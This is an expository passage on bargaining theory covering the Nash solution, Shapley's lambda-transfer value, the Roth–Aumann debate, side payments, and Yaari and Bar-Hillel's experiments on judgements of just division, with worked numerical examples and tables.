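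Bargains do not reveal the whole Nash ranking. The outcomes (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same product, and bargainers who could have either would choose a lottery between them, so neither is ever revealed preferred to the other. Nash bargainers with only A′ and B′ to choose from would also choose a lottery, which gives B′ about 55% of the time and has a product of 4.65. The preference for B′ over A′ shows up only through a chain of bargains in which each outcome is chosen over the next, and eleven bargains are enough to get from B′ to A′. The reversed preference appears in a single bargain, because the group would choose (2, 2.5) from the set of all lotteries between it and (1, 3.05).

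Peters and Wakker also prove that the group utility must be strictly quasiconcave, which implies that any lottery between two different but equally good outcomes is better than either. Independence would make the lottery exactly as good as they are, so every rule covered by their theorem breaks independence, not just the Nash solution. This happens because the rule must choose a single point, and that point must change continuously with the options. Suppose the frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, k). A group that maximizes u₁ + u₂ chooses (1, 0) if k is slightly below 1 and (0, k) if k is slightly above 1. At k = 1, every point on the frontier is tied. The Nash solution is always (1/2, k/2), so it changes smoothly with k. In Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), a variant of Harsanyi's theorem that gives up independence to allow for fairness also leads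 to a strictly quasiconcave group utility.

A group might also drop completeness, the requirement that it rank every pair of outcomes. Nakada and Nakamura describe a group that can't decide between an equal outcome with low utilities and an unequal one with a high total, and so accepts either. If a new option improves on the equal outcome for everyone, the group might sensibly reject the old equal outcome and accept either the new option or the unequal one. Arrow's choice axiom forbids this, because if the unequal outcome is still acceptable, the old equal one must be too. In some of the rules that Nakada and Nakamura propose instead, one outcome beats another only if it has the higher Nash product under each of several sets of weights, so these rules leave some pairs unranked.

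### When the fallback changes

The Nash solution has a single ranking only while the disagreement point stays the same. In set A, it chooses (0.71, 0.71) when the disagreement point is (0, 0), and (0.81, 0.58) when that point moves to (0.4, 0). Both outcomes are available in both cases, but the group's preference between them reverses. The products of the two people's gains over the disagreement point are 0.50 and 0.47 in the first case, and 0.22 and 0.24 in the second.

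If each person's utility were measured from the fallback, the formula would be u₁u₂ in both cases, but the same outcome would get different numbers in each. A group could consistently keep a separate ranking for every fallback, but it would still differ from Harsanyi's group, whose utility depends only on the lottery it gets and not on what would have happened without an agreement.

Some changes in the fallback have no effect on the Nash solution. Rachmilevitch discusses a condition that requires the agreement to stay the same when the fallback moves part of the way towards the agreed outcome. For example, an interim deal might secure half of everyone's expected gain while talks continue. The Nash solution meets the condition because everyone's remaining gain shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio of the weights stays the same.

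The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not meet it. In the capped triangle, an interim deal halfway to (1/3, 2/3) makes the new fallback (1/6, 1/3). Person 1 can then gain at most 1/3 more and person 2 at most 1/2 more. The solution moves to about (0.37, 0.63), so person 1 would want the interim deal and person 2 would not.

### Which premises each rule keeps

All the bargaining rules discussed here allow the individuals to be expected-utility maximizers. The table compares how the rules treat the group's preferences and unanimity.

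| Rule for two people | One ranking and contraction consistency, with d fixed | Same ranking when d changes | Independence | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | No | No | Yes, where both people gain |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | No | No | Its choice is always on the frontier |
| Egalitarian | Yes | No | No | Only if both people strictly prefer the change |

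With the fallback fixed, the Nash solution violates only one of the expected-utility axioms, independence. It also usually respects unanimity. If one lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody, one gain rises and the other doesn't fall, so the product rises unless the other person's gain stays at zero, which makes the product zero for both lotteries. Harsanyi's group can rank outcomes worse than the fallback, but the Nash ranking has to exclude them because multiplying two losses gives a positive number.

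The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule provides no single ranking to compare with the individuals' preferences, so unanimity has a narrower meaning for it. With two people, the rule never chooses an outcome when another feasible one would be better for one person and no worse for the other. The egalitarian rule sometimes does. If person 1 can get at most 1 and person 2 at most 3, and both can get their maximum together, it chooses (1, 1) over (1, 3). When either person can always accept less, the egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller of the two gains, which is 1 in both outcomes.

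A group could use products and still satisfy independence if it calculated the product for each final outcome and then took the expected value, but it would violate unanimity. A pair of lotteries that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use to explain Harsanyi's theorem helps to show why. In the first, a coin toss gives both people a good result or both a bad one. In the second, the toss decides which of them gets the good result. Suppose a good result is worth 0.9 in the first lottery and 1 in the second, while a bad result is always worth 0. Each person has an expected utility of 0.45 in the first lottery and 0.5 in the second, so both prefer the second, and the Nash solution agrees. But the expected product of the final utilities is 0.405 in the first lottery and 0 in the second, where one person always gets a bad result. A group that maximized the expected product would therefore choose the first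 lottery, even though both members prefer the second.

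## Shapley's view: the weights come out of the bargain

Harsanyi's group needs its weights before it can choose. In the late 1960s Shapley proposed the opposite order, in which the parties' bargain determines how much one person's utility counts relative to another's. On this view, it is not a defect that the weights change with the options, because the parties never had a fixed comparison of their utilities that the change could contradict.

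### Comparing utilities through a bargain

Economists generally thought comparisons of utility between people were too unreliable to build a theory on. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967, reprinted 1988), Shapley did not build on them either, but argued that negotiators end up making them anyway. Negotiators have to work out how badly they want things as well as which things they want, and each concession trades some of one person's utility for some of another's. Shapley opens the paper by calling utility comparison a "nonbasic, derivative concept" with an important and sometimes hidden role in theories of bargaining and social welfare.

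Shapley first showed that a bargaining theory needs more than each person's ranking of the outcomes. Suppose two people divide one unit of utility, so the frontier is u₁ + u₂ = 1, and a rule picks (0.5, 0.5). Replacing u₁ by √u₁ and u₂ by 1 − √(1 − u₂) preserves each person's ranking and leaves the frontier unchanged, so a rule that used only rankings would pick (0.5, 0.5) again. But on the new scales, that is the outcome that used to be (0.25, 0.75), so the rule's choice has changed even though the rankings have not. The only efficient outcomes that keep their old numbers are the two in which one person gets everything, so no efficient rule based on rankings alone can always give both people something. Utilities that allow only a change of zero and unit avoid the problem, because they rule out nonlinear changes like these.

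### Efficient and fair on the same scales

When negotiators compare utilities, they can use efficiency weights to find the outcome with the largest weighted total and equity weights to judge whether the parties have gained equally. The two sets of weights could logically differ, but Shapley's principle is that an outcome is acceptable only if a single set makes it both efficient and fair. If one unit of Ann's utility is worth three of Bob's when they look for the best total, it should also be worth three when they ask who has gained more.

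For two people, this principle leads straight to Nash. Let x be a feasible outcome at which the gains over the disagreement point, g₁ and g₂, are both positive. Then x is the Nash solution exactly when some positive weights meet two conditions:

- x maximizes λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ over the feasible set (efficiency);
- λ₁g₁ = λ₂g₂ (equity).

Half of the proof is already in place, since the Nash solution maximizes the sum whose weights are the reciprocals of the gains, and those weights make both weighted gains equal to 1. For the other half, suppose x meets both conditions, and multiply the weights by a constant so that λ₁g₁ = λ₂g₂ = 1. Take any other feasible outcome at which the gains h₁ and h₂ are non-negative. By the efficiency condition, λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ is at most 2. Two non-negative numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, so

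λ₁λ₂h₁h₂ ≤ 1 = λ₁λ₂g₁g₂.

Dividing by λ₁λ₂ gives h₁h₂ ≤ g₁g₂, so no feasible outcome has a larger product of gains than x.

In set B, the principle works like a search for an exchange rate. For each ratio of weights, the table gives the outcome with the largest weighted sum. It also gives the utilities the two people would have if they could pool that sum and split it equally at the same rate.

| λ₁ : λ₂ | Outcome with the largest sum | Equal split of that sum | Is the split feasible in B? |
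|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | (0.32, 2.85) | (1.58, 1.58) | No |
| 2 : 1 | (0.55, 2.50) | (0.90, 1.80) | No |
| 3 : 1 | (0.71, 2.12) | (0.71, 2.12) | Yes |
| 6 : 1 | (0.89, 1.34) | (0.56, 3.35) | No |

Raising person 1's weight moves the efficient outcome in person 1's favour. It also makes each unit of person 1's utility count for more in the split, so person 1's fair share contains fewer units. The two columns match only at 3:1, which gives the Nash solution. In set A they match at 1:1.

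### Three or more parties

With three people, two of them may do well without the third, and a fair outcome should presumably reflect that. Shapley had already solved this problem in 1953 for games in which players can pay each other money. In his solution, players join a group one at a time, and each is paid whatever they add to the group's earnings. A player's Shapley value is the average of these payments over every possible order of arrival. Suppose Ann owns a left glove, Bob and Carol each own a right glove, and a pair sells for $6. Ann adds $6 in the two-thirds of orders where she doesn't arrive first, so her value is $4. Bob adds $6 only if Ann arrives first and he arrives second, which happens in one of the six orders, so his value is $1. Carol's value is also $1, by the same reasoning.

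Many groups cannot pay each other in anything that everyone values at a constant rate. Shapley's solution for these cases is the λ-transfer value, also known as the Shapley NTU value (for "non-transferable utility"). Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, gives a definition that comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a positive weight for each player.
2. For every coalition, calculate the largest weighted sum of utilities that its members could reach on their own, and treat that sum as money they could share freely.
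3. Calculate the Shapley value of this imaginary money game.
4. Divide each player's amount by the player's weight to turn it back into utility. If the whole group can reach the resulting utilities without any transfers, the outcome is a λ-transfer value. If it can't, discard the weights and try others.

The transfers are hypothetical, and the weights are kept only if the players can reach the resulting split without them. With two players, the Shapley value splits the gain from cooperation equally, so the procedure is the same as the search in the table and ends at the Nash solution.

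Harsanyi developed most of this idea before Shapley. In papers of 1959 and 1963, he extended Nash's solution to many players, with weights that the solution itself determines. Every coalition gives each of its members an equal dividend, measured in weighted utility, and a player's final utility comes from adding up the dividends from all the coalitions the player belongs to. Harsanyi required fairness within every coalition, using only what that coalition could achieve without transfers. Shapley checked feasibility only for the whole group, which makes his value easier to calculate but also left it more open to criticism.

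### Finding the weights

Aumann compares the weights to prices in a competitive market, with the Shapley value of the money game in the role of demand. The comparison suggests why suitable weights usually exist. For any trial weights, some players receive less in the efficient outcome than the Shapley value says they are due, and others receive more. Raise the weights of the underpaid players a little and lower those of the overpaid. This defines a continuous map from sets of weights to sets of weights, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set maps to itself. There nobody is underpaid or overpaid, so the outcome is a λ-transfer value. (If several outcomes tie for the largest sum, the argument needs a version of the theorem that allows for ties.)

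The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that any particular procedure will find them. An obvious procedure for two people is to guess the weights, find the outcome with the largest weighted sum, reset each person's weight to the reciprocal of their gain there, and repeat. In set B this procedure cycles. Weights of 1:1 lead to (0.316, 2.846), where the reciprocals are in the ratio 9:1, and weights of 9:1 lead to (0.949, 0.949), where the ratio is 1:1 again. Taking the geometric mean of the old and new ratios gives the right ratio, 3:1, in one step, since the geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3.

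Near the solution, the unmodified procedure converges if a 1% change in the ratio of the weights changes the ratio of the gains by less than 1%. On the frontiers of A and B the change is exactly 1%, so the procedure cycles. On the more sharply bent frontier u₁³ + u₂³ = 1 the change is 0.5%, and weights that start at 4:1 go to 0.5:1, then 1.41:1, then 0.84:1, approaching 1:1. On frontiers flatter than those of A and B, the procedure overshoots by more each time. Parties who look for their weights by trial and error therefore need to adjust them cautiously, especially where small changes in the weights change the outcome a lot.

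The fixed-point argument can also give someone a weight of zero. Shapley allowed this, but Aumann's definition rules it out, partly because a zero weight is hard to interpret. Some games have no value. Aumann constructs a two-player game in which each player can secure 0 alone, every joint outcome leaves both below 0, and no weights work. He calls the example "highly pathological", and sensible players would not bargain in that situation.

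Some games with three or more players have several values, each with its own weights. Harsanyi's solution can also give several answers, and he suggested a second round of bargaining to choose among them. Aumann sees nothing wrong with having more than one answer. He compares this to civil law, where several statutes may apply to one case and judges in different places reach different verdicts. The analogy is a reasonable defence of the theory as a description of compromise, but it is less help to a group that needs one set of weights to act on.

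### Roth's three players

Alvin Roth thought that the λ-transfer value could give an answer that no rational players would accept. The players in his 1980 example face these options, where p is a number between 0 and ½:

| Coalition | What its members can get |
|---|---|
| Any player alone | 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 | ½ each |
| Players 1 and 3 | p for player 1, 1 − p for player 3 |
| Players 2 and 3 | p for player 2, 1 − p for player 3 |
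| All three | Any lottery over the three deals, with 0 for whoever is left out |

Players 1 and 2 both prefer their deal with each other to any other available outcome, and they don't need player 3's consent. Roth concluded that (½, ½, 0) is the only outcome consistent with rational play.

The λ-transfer value is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Any lottery that gives all three deals some chance is efficient only under equal weights. With equal weights, every pair is worth 1 in the imaginary money game, since ½ + ½ and p + (1 − p) both equal 1. The three players are therefore interchangeable in that game, and each is due a third. They can also reach those utilities without transfers. If p is 0.1, for example, they can give the deal between players 1 and 2 about a 63% chance and each of the other deals about 18.5%.

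The value does not depend on p. Each player gets a third whether player 1's share of a deal with player 3 is 0.49 or 0.01. In the money game, players 1 and 3 have a pot of 1 that they can divide as they like, but in the real game player 3 cannot pass any of the 1 − p to player 1. Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, called such results "highly counter-intuitive" and applied the criticism to Harsanyi's solution as well as Shapley's.

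The economist Wayne Shafer made a related objection about markets in the same year. In a simple case of the kind he had in mind, Ann owns one unit of bread and Bob owns one unit of cheese. Both care only about sandwiches, so each one's utility is the smaller of their amounts of bread and cheese. Carol owns nothing, and her utility is half the total amount of food she has. Under equal weights, Ann and Bob together are worth 1, and so are all three together. Carol and either one of them are worth ½, because Carol can use bread or cheese alone while Ann and Bob need both. The Shapley value is 5/12 each for Ann and Bob and 1/6 for Carol, so Carol gets a sixth of all the food even though she contributed none.

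Zero weights can also make identical traders fare differently. *Non Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* adds an exact copy of a trader to a market like this one and gives the copy a weight of zero. The original traders keep the same shares, and the copy gets nothing. The paper then builds a market in which identical traders fare differently even though everyone's weight is positive.

### Replies to Roth and Shafer

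Aumann's *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985) defends the answer of a third each. Players 1 and 2 are not certain to make a deal with each other, because player 3 may approach either of them first. If player 1 turns player 3 down, player 3 can make the same offer to player 2, and if player 2 accepts, player 1 gets nothing. Player 1 may therefore prefer to accept p.

The strength of this reply depends on p. Player 1 should accept player 3's offer if the chance of being left out after a refusal exceeds 1 − 2p. When p is 0.45, that threshold is 10%. When p is 0.1, it is 80%, and player 1 would need to be very pessimistic about player 2, who would also get five times as much from a deal with player 1 as from one with player 3. So the reply makes equal shares plausible when p is close to ½ but gives them little support when p is small, though the value is the same in both cases. It also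 assumes that players 1 and 2 can't talk first and sign an agreement, which any coalition is usually allowed to do in theories of cooperation.

In *Econometrica* in July 1986, Roth (1986) replied with *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, and Aumann followed with a rejoinder. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, declined to take sides and remarked that the truth, if there was one, lay somewhere in between.

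Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, replied that cooperative solution concepts in general run into difficulties like Roth's, and recommended modelling the negotiation move by move instead. Yuan Ju and Juan Vidal-Puga have since done this for Shapley's value. *Decentralized multilateral bargaining* describes a procedure of offers and counteroffers, with partial agreements along the way, that leads to the λ-transfer value. The procedure makes the value easier to understand, but it won't satisfy Roth, because it excludes nobody and his case rests on players 1 and 2 being free to leave player 3 out.

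Harsanyi's solution does better on these examples than Roth's criticism suggests. Hart, in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, computed it for both Roth's and Shafer's games and found that the difficulties disappeared. The calculation for Roth's game is short if players can always accept less than a deal offers. With equal weights, players 1 and 2 pay each other dividends of ½. In a deal between players 1 and 3, the dividends have to be equal and player 1 can get only p, so each receives p. The same goes for players 2 and 3. These dividends add up to 1 + 4p, which is more than the 1 available, so each player gives back 4p/3. The result is

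(½ − p/3, ½ − p/3, 2p/3).

As p falls to 0, this approaches Roth's outcome, and as p rises to ½, it approaches equal shares. In the sandwich market, Ann can get nothing from a deal with Carol alone, so that coalition yields no dividends. The coalition of Bob and Carol yields none either, and Carol ends up with nothing.

Three-player games therefore support the idea that weights can come out of a bargain, but they do not settle which weights or which outcome. The problem arises from what the theory supposes smaller coalitions could do with imaginary money. Two-party bargains have no smaller coalitions except the individuals themselves, so Roth's objection does not apply to the theorem connecting Shapley's principle with the Nash solution.

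### Aumann's axioms

Aumann also tried to justify the λ-transfer value by deriving it from conditions that don't mention weights. Efficiency, scale invariance, and contraction consistency when only the whole group's options shrink come from Nash. Another condition is that if a fixed pot is available only when every member of some coalition cooperates, those members split it equally. The last important condition, conditional additivity, is that if y is a value of one game and z a value of another, then y + z is a value of the combined game, provided that it is efficient there. Only the λ-transfer value satisfies these conditions together with two minor ones.

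Shapley presented the weights as part of the solution, at least as important as the payoffs. Under Aumann's axioms, they are more like a method of calculation. Someone who finds the axioms convincing can accept the outcome without believing that the bargain reveals how much one person's utility is worth compared with another's.

Conditional additivity is also the closest this approach comes to Harsanyi's independence premise. Aumann explains it with a coin toss. If the same outcome is a reasonable compromise in two games, and a fair coin will decide which one the players face, that outcome is still reasonable before the toss, unless the players can use the uncertainty to their mutual advantage. This exception, which Harsanyi's premise lacks, covers the cases in which the weights change. If the coin decides between sets A and B, two people who plan to use the Nash solution either way expect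 (0.71, 1.41). By agreeing beforehand to use weights of 2:1 in either set, they could expect (0.72, 1.47), which is better for both. The axiom does not apply to A and B because the average of two efficient outcomes is efficient only when one set of weights supports both.

Aumann defends contraction consistency with a story about a committee of eminent theorists who had to invite a speaker. After a long discussion of three candidates, they chose one, whom he calls Adams. Aumann then remembered that another candidate, Brown, would be away at the time, and suggested reopening the discussion. His colleagues laughed, including one who had recently criticized contraction consistency after a talk. Aumann thinks they were right to laugh, since a compromise reached with Brown in the running was still a good compromise without him. He concedes that the condition is much less convincing if a value is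 meant to predict the average result of many negotiations, because removing options can change an average. Without contraction consistency, the remaining axioms allow other rules too, but every outcome those rules select is still a λ-transfer value.

The axioms are not enough to choose between Shapley's solution and Harsanyi's, because Hart proved that formally identical axioms characterize Harsanyi's. Hart applies them to the payoffs of every coalition, while Aumann applies them only to the payoffs of the whole group. Hart conjectures that Shapley's version may suit large groups better. In a perfectly competitive market with very many traders, the λ-transfer values are all competitive equilibria, so the weights come from a competitive equilibrium, as the Negishi weights in climate models do.

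### Virtual currencies and threats

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on the AI Alignment Forum, arrived at much the same theory while looking for ways AI agents might bargain, and later found that Harsanyi had got there first. *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum and treats the weights as prices. Every point on a smooth frontier implies a rate at which each agent's utility converts into a virtual currency. If one unit of Alice's utility costs three times as much of this currency as one unit of Bob's, her weight in the sum is three times his.

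Diffractor then applies the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value of Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, a rule designed for agents who can actually pay each other. The agents earn as much as they can together and split it equally, then adjust the split for how well each would do in a contest where both try to maximize their own money minus the other's. If two agents can earn 10 together and the first would finish 4 ahead in the contest, the first gets 7 and the second gets 3. When the payments are virtual, an outcome counts as a solution if the rule, applied at that outcome's own prices, gives every agent what the outcome gives them. This is the same as Shapley's test of feasibility. In a two-party bargain with a fixed fallback, it selects the Nash solution.

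The contest makes the weights depend on threats. In earlier examples the fallback was given, but here it depends on what each side could do to the other. With more than two agents, every coalition has a contest with everyone outside it. An agent can improve its share by becoming better at harming the others, even if nobody carries out a threat. This is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to build the resulting weights into an agent permanently. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* looks for rules that reward the ability to harm others less.

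### Real side payments

The parties don't need an imaginary currency if they can pay each other in a real one. Suppose the two people in sets A and B can also exchange coins, each coin is worth one unit of utility to either person, and both have plenty. Every frontier then becomes a straight line along which one person gains exactly what the other loses, so the weights are 1:1 in both sets. In B, they choose the option worth (0.32, 2.85), which has the largest unweighted sum, and person 2 pays person 1 about 1.26 coins, leaving each with about 1.58. In A, they choose (0.71, 0.71) and nobody pays anything.

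Changes in the fallback no longer affect the weights either. If person 1 has a fallback worth 0.4 in set A, the two still choose the option worth (0.71, 0.71), and person 2 pays person 1 0.2 coins. Bargaining power affects only the payment. A pair with enough coins therefore chooses among options as Harsanyi's fixed-weight group would, with weights that reflect what a coin is worth to each person. As on any straight frontier, the weights don't determine the size of the payment.

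*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, recommends this approach and gives an example in which Alice and Bob divide a pile of tokens. In the version its readers discuss, there are 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Without side payments, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. Measured in dollars, Alice's weight is then a billion times Bob's. With side payments, Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice $500 million, and the weights are equal.

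Some readers found the second division no fairer than the first. One objected that it puts no value on Bob's ability to get more for the tokens. Another thought that Alice had no reason to expect more than a dollar, the most she could have made from the whole pile. The post's author replied that the billion dollars exists only if both agree, which puts them in the same position, though Bob should first recover anything he had paid to acquire his ability. The dispute is only about the payment, since nobody suggested that Alice should cash in any of the tokens.

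A currency can also leave someone worse off. Aumann gives an example in which two players can reach any utilities with u₁ + u₂ ≤ 6 and u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 8, and both get 0 if they disagree. The Nash solution is (4, 2), where player 2 has twice player 1's weight. If the players can transfer utility one for one, the second limit no longer matters and the solution becomes (3, 3), with equal weights. Player 1 loses a quarter of their utility, so they would have good reason to vote against the currency.

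The weights stay fixed only if everyone values the currency at a constant rate and has enough of it to pay for any change of option. Both conditions are reasonable for a couple deciding who does the dishes. But Alice doesn't value money at a constant rate if the first million dollars would change her life and the five-hundredth would hardly matter. The frontier then bends again, and the weights depend on the options.

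## Yaari's comparison of Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley and Nash

Shapley asked for a single set of weights that makes an outcome both efficient and equitable. As Matveenko recounts, the economist Menahem Yaari linked these two conditions to rival theories of justice in his 1981 paper *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, reading efficiency as utilitarian and equity as egalitarian. The economist Francis Edgeworth, a utilitarian writing a century before Yaari, wanted the largest sum of utility. The philosopher John Rawls held that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible.

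### The two rules in set B

With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the two theories become two rules that use the same weights:

- The Rawlsian rule maximizes the smaller of λ₁u₁ and λ₂u₂.
- The Edgeworthian rule maximizes λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂.

In set B, the Rawlsian rule makes the two weighted utilities equal, since otherwise the person with the higher weighted utility could give something up to help the other.

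| λ₁ : λ₂ | Rawlsian outcome | Edgeworthian outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.32, 2.85) |
| 2 : 1 | (0.83, 1.66) | (0.55, 2.50) |
| 3 : 1 | (0.71, 2.12) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| 6 : 1 | (0.45, 2.68) | (0.89, 1.34) |
| 9 : 1 | (0.32, 2.85) | (0.95, 0.95) |

Raising person 1's weight moves the Edgeworthian outcome in person 1's favour and the Rawlsian outcome in person 2's favour. At weights of 9:1, each rule chooses the outcome that the other chose at 1:1. The two rules agree only at 3:1, where both choose the Nash solution.

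### What the shared weights measure

A utilitarian who weights two people equally presumably has some reason to think that a unit of utility matters as much for one as for the other. Nobody has such a reason for weights of 3:1. Those weights are special only because they make the two rules agree in set B, and in set A the same two people would need weights of 1:1. Rachmilevitch (2015), in *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem*, notes that adding utilities has no ethical significance if they are not comparable. If the shared weights don't reflect a comparison of the two people's utilities, Yaari's two theories of justice agree only mathematically.

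Argenziano and Gilboa contrast two kinds of weights. A competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of utilities whose weights follow "one dollar one vote". Edgeworth's weights follow "one person one vote", because he proposed to count everyone's smallest noticeable improvement equally. Someone who accepts Edgeworth's weights can use them to criticize a market or a bargain. But the shared weights cannot be used to criticize the Nash solution, because they are calculated from it.

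The weights also depend on which two principles we want to reconcile. In the capped triangle, where u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and person 1 can get at most 1/2, weights of 1:1 reconcile the largest sum with equal gains, and the outcome is Nash's (1/2, 1/2). We could instead reconcile equal gains with equal losses, where a person's loss is the shortfall from their best possible result. The best possible results must then be equal on the weighted scales, so the weights are 2:1 and the outcome is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (1/3, 2/3). Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, proves that for two people the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant solution that always gives each person at least the smaller of their equal-gain and equal-loss payoffs.

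Shapley would answer the objection by saying that the parties had no earlier comparison that the weights could misstate. Rachmilevitch offers a reply that gives the comparison more moral content. In it, every bargaining problem has its own people, whose utilities are already on the right scales. Sums and equal gains then mean something within each problem, and scale invariance becomes the principle that, across different groups, your share of a pie should not depend on how intensely the other person wants pie. Someone could reasonably hold that principle. But the reply doesn't cover two people who face set A one day and set B the next, which is the case where Harsanyi requires the weights to stay the same.

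### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) tested bargaining rules and theories of justice against people's judgements. Most of their respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980. Each applicant had five minutes to answer a single question about justice at the end of the entrance examination.

In the first, Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they want only for "vitamin F". Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of the vitamin from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. They can't trade afterwards. Some respondents chose the most just division, and others judged how Jones and Smith would divide the fruit if both wanted to be just. The two groups' answers hardly differed.

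Other versions reduced Smith's 50 milligrams to 20 or 9.1. In the taste versions, Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either fruit in one version and up to 20 cents in another. In the belief version, Jones and Smith disagreed about how much of the vitamin the fruits contain, and nobody knew the truth. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each division. In every row but the first, Smith gets all the avocados and the remaining grapefruit. A dash means the division was not an option.

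| Division | Needs, 50 mg | Needs, 20 mg | Needs, 9.1 mg | Tastes, 50¢ | Tastes, 20¢ | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each man | 8 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| 2 grapefruit to Jones | – | – | 38 | – | – | – |
| 4 grapefruit to Jones | – | 82 | – | – | 6 | – |
| 6 grapefruit to Jones | 0 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit to Jones | 82 | 7 | 6 | 28 | 28 | 51 |
| 9 grapefruit to Jones | 8 | – | – | 24 | – | 4 |
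| 12 grapefruit to Jones | 2 | 3 | 12 | 35 | 47 | 7 |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 146 | 52 | 122 | 102 | 145 |

If both men get nothing when they disagree, the Nash solution gives Jones all 12 grapefruit in every version. In the first, Jones then gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600. The product is 720,000, compared with 640,000 if each gets 800. Only 2% of respondents chose the Nash division, while 82% chose 800 milligrams each, which is also what the Rawlsian rule recommends when a milligram counts equally for both men. (If the fallback is an equal split of the fruit, the Nash solution gives Jones nine grapefruit, which 8% chose.)

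The Nash division is fair in Shapley's sense only if each of Smith's milligrams counts as much as two of Jones's. When Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, the Nash division gives him 240 milligrams, and each must count as much as five of Jones's. At 9.1 milligrams per fruit, the ratio is about eleven to one. The weight on Smith's milligrams rises just enough to offset the decline in his metabolism, so the division of the fruit never changes. Most respondents seem to have compared milligrams without weighting them. In the 20-milligram version, 82% gave Jones only four grapefruit, which again makes the two men's intake equal. So for needs, they rejected the principle that Jones's share should not depend on the scale of Smith's utility.

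Fewer respondents chose equal intake as it left Jones with fewer grapefruit. At 9.1 milligrams, it leaves Jones with two, and 38% chose it.

The answers changed a great deal when the same numbers described tastes. The Nash division became the most popular choice, with 35% in one version and 47% in the other, and few people compensated Smith for being willing to pay less. This gives some support to scale invariance in matters of taste, but it doesn't clearly support Nash, because in these problems the division that maximizes the product also maximizes the unweighted sum.

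Respondents were more evenly divided when the two men differed in their beliefs. About a third split both fruits equally, although each man, given his own beliefs, would have preferred that Jones get nine grapefruit and Smith everything else. Half chose the division in which each man believes he gets 800 milligrams. Most of the 44 economists and economics graduate students who answered the question did the same, although they had several weeks to think about it and their training should have made them wary of comparing numbers based on conflicting beliefs. In another question, an executor divides a $1,000 estate between a brother who thinks it is worth $1,200 and one who thinks it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52% chose equal amounts and 48% chose a 600–400 split, which lets each brother believe he has half.

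Another question was about needs, like the first, and had the same feasible set of utilities. Jones now needs vitamin F from the grapefruit, but can use it only with half as much vitamin G, which comes from the avocados, and Smith needs only vitamin G. Here 38% of 110 respondents chose the Nash outcome of 1,200 and 600, compared with 2% in the first question. The share choosing equal utilities fell from 82% to 37%. A possible explanation is that the avocados are the only fruit both men want, and the Nash outcome splits them equally. Any rule that depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point must give the same utilities in both questions, so none can match both sets of answers.

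These were quick judgements about imaginary fruit, and the examination may have encouraged applicants to look for a correct answer. Yaari and Bar-Hillel reply that the results also held in relaxed lecture audiences, and that what people judge to be just matters more here than what they would do. The study is evidence against treating the shared weights as a measure of need when a natural unit, such as milligrams, is available, but it does not test Nash's solution as a prediction of how self-interested people bargain. The respondents didn't consistently favour any of the other rules either, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel conclude that a satisfactory theory of justice needs "considerable detail and finesse".

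### Nash as a compromise

Someone who already has a common scale can find some moral value in the Nash solution without Shapley's weights, by comparing it with the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions on that scale. For two people, each person's Nash payoff always lies between their egalitarian and utilitarian payoffs. Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness, Efficiency, and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, proves that no other scale-invariant solution has this property. This is because the egalitarian and utilitarian outcomes are the same point on the scales defined by Shapley's weights, so a solution that always lies between them must select that point. Scale invariance then requires it to select the same actual outcome on every other scale.

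Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, also gives egalitarians a reason to accept outcomes in this range. Suppose that two people may be able to transfer utility after choosing an option. If transfers are free, an egalitarian should choose the option with the largest total utility and then equalize. If transfers are impossible, the egalitarian should choose the option with equal gains. When the frontier is smooth, every outcome between these two is the egalitarian's best choice before transfers for some cost of transfer. However, this argument supports the whole range and does not single out the Nash solution.

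The claim that Nash leans towards utilitarianism depends on a particular midpoint. Set each person's best possible result to 1, and consider a rule that maximizes the average of the sum of utilities and the smaller utility:

½(u₁ + u₂) + ½ min(u₁, u₂).

The half-and-half rule gives the worse-off person twice the weight of the other. The Nash solution always gives each person at least half of their best possible result, so neither gains more than twice as much as the other. Since the Nash weights are the reciprocals of the gains, the worse-off person's weight is never more than twice the other's. The Nash solution therefore never goes further towards equality than the half-and-half rule.

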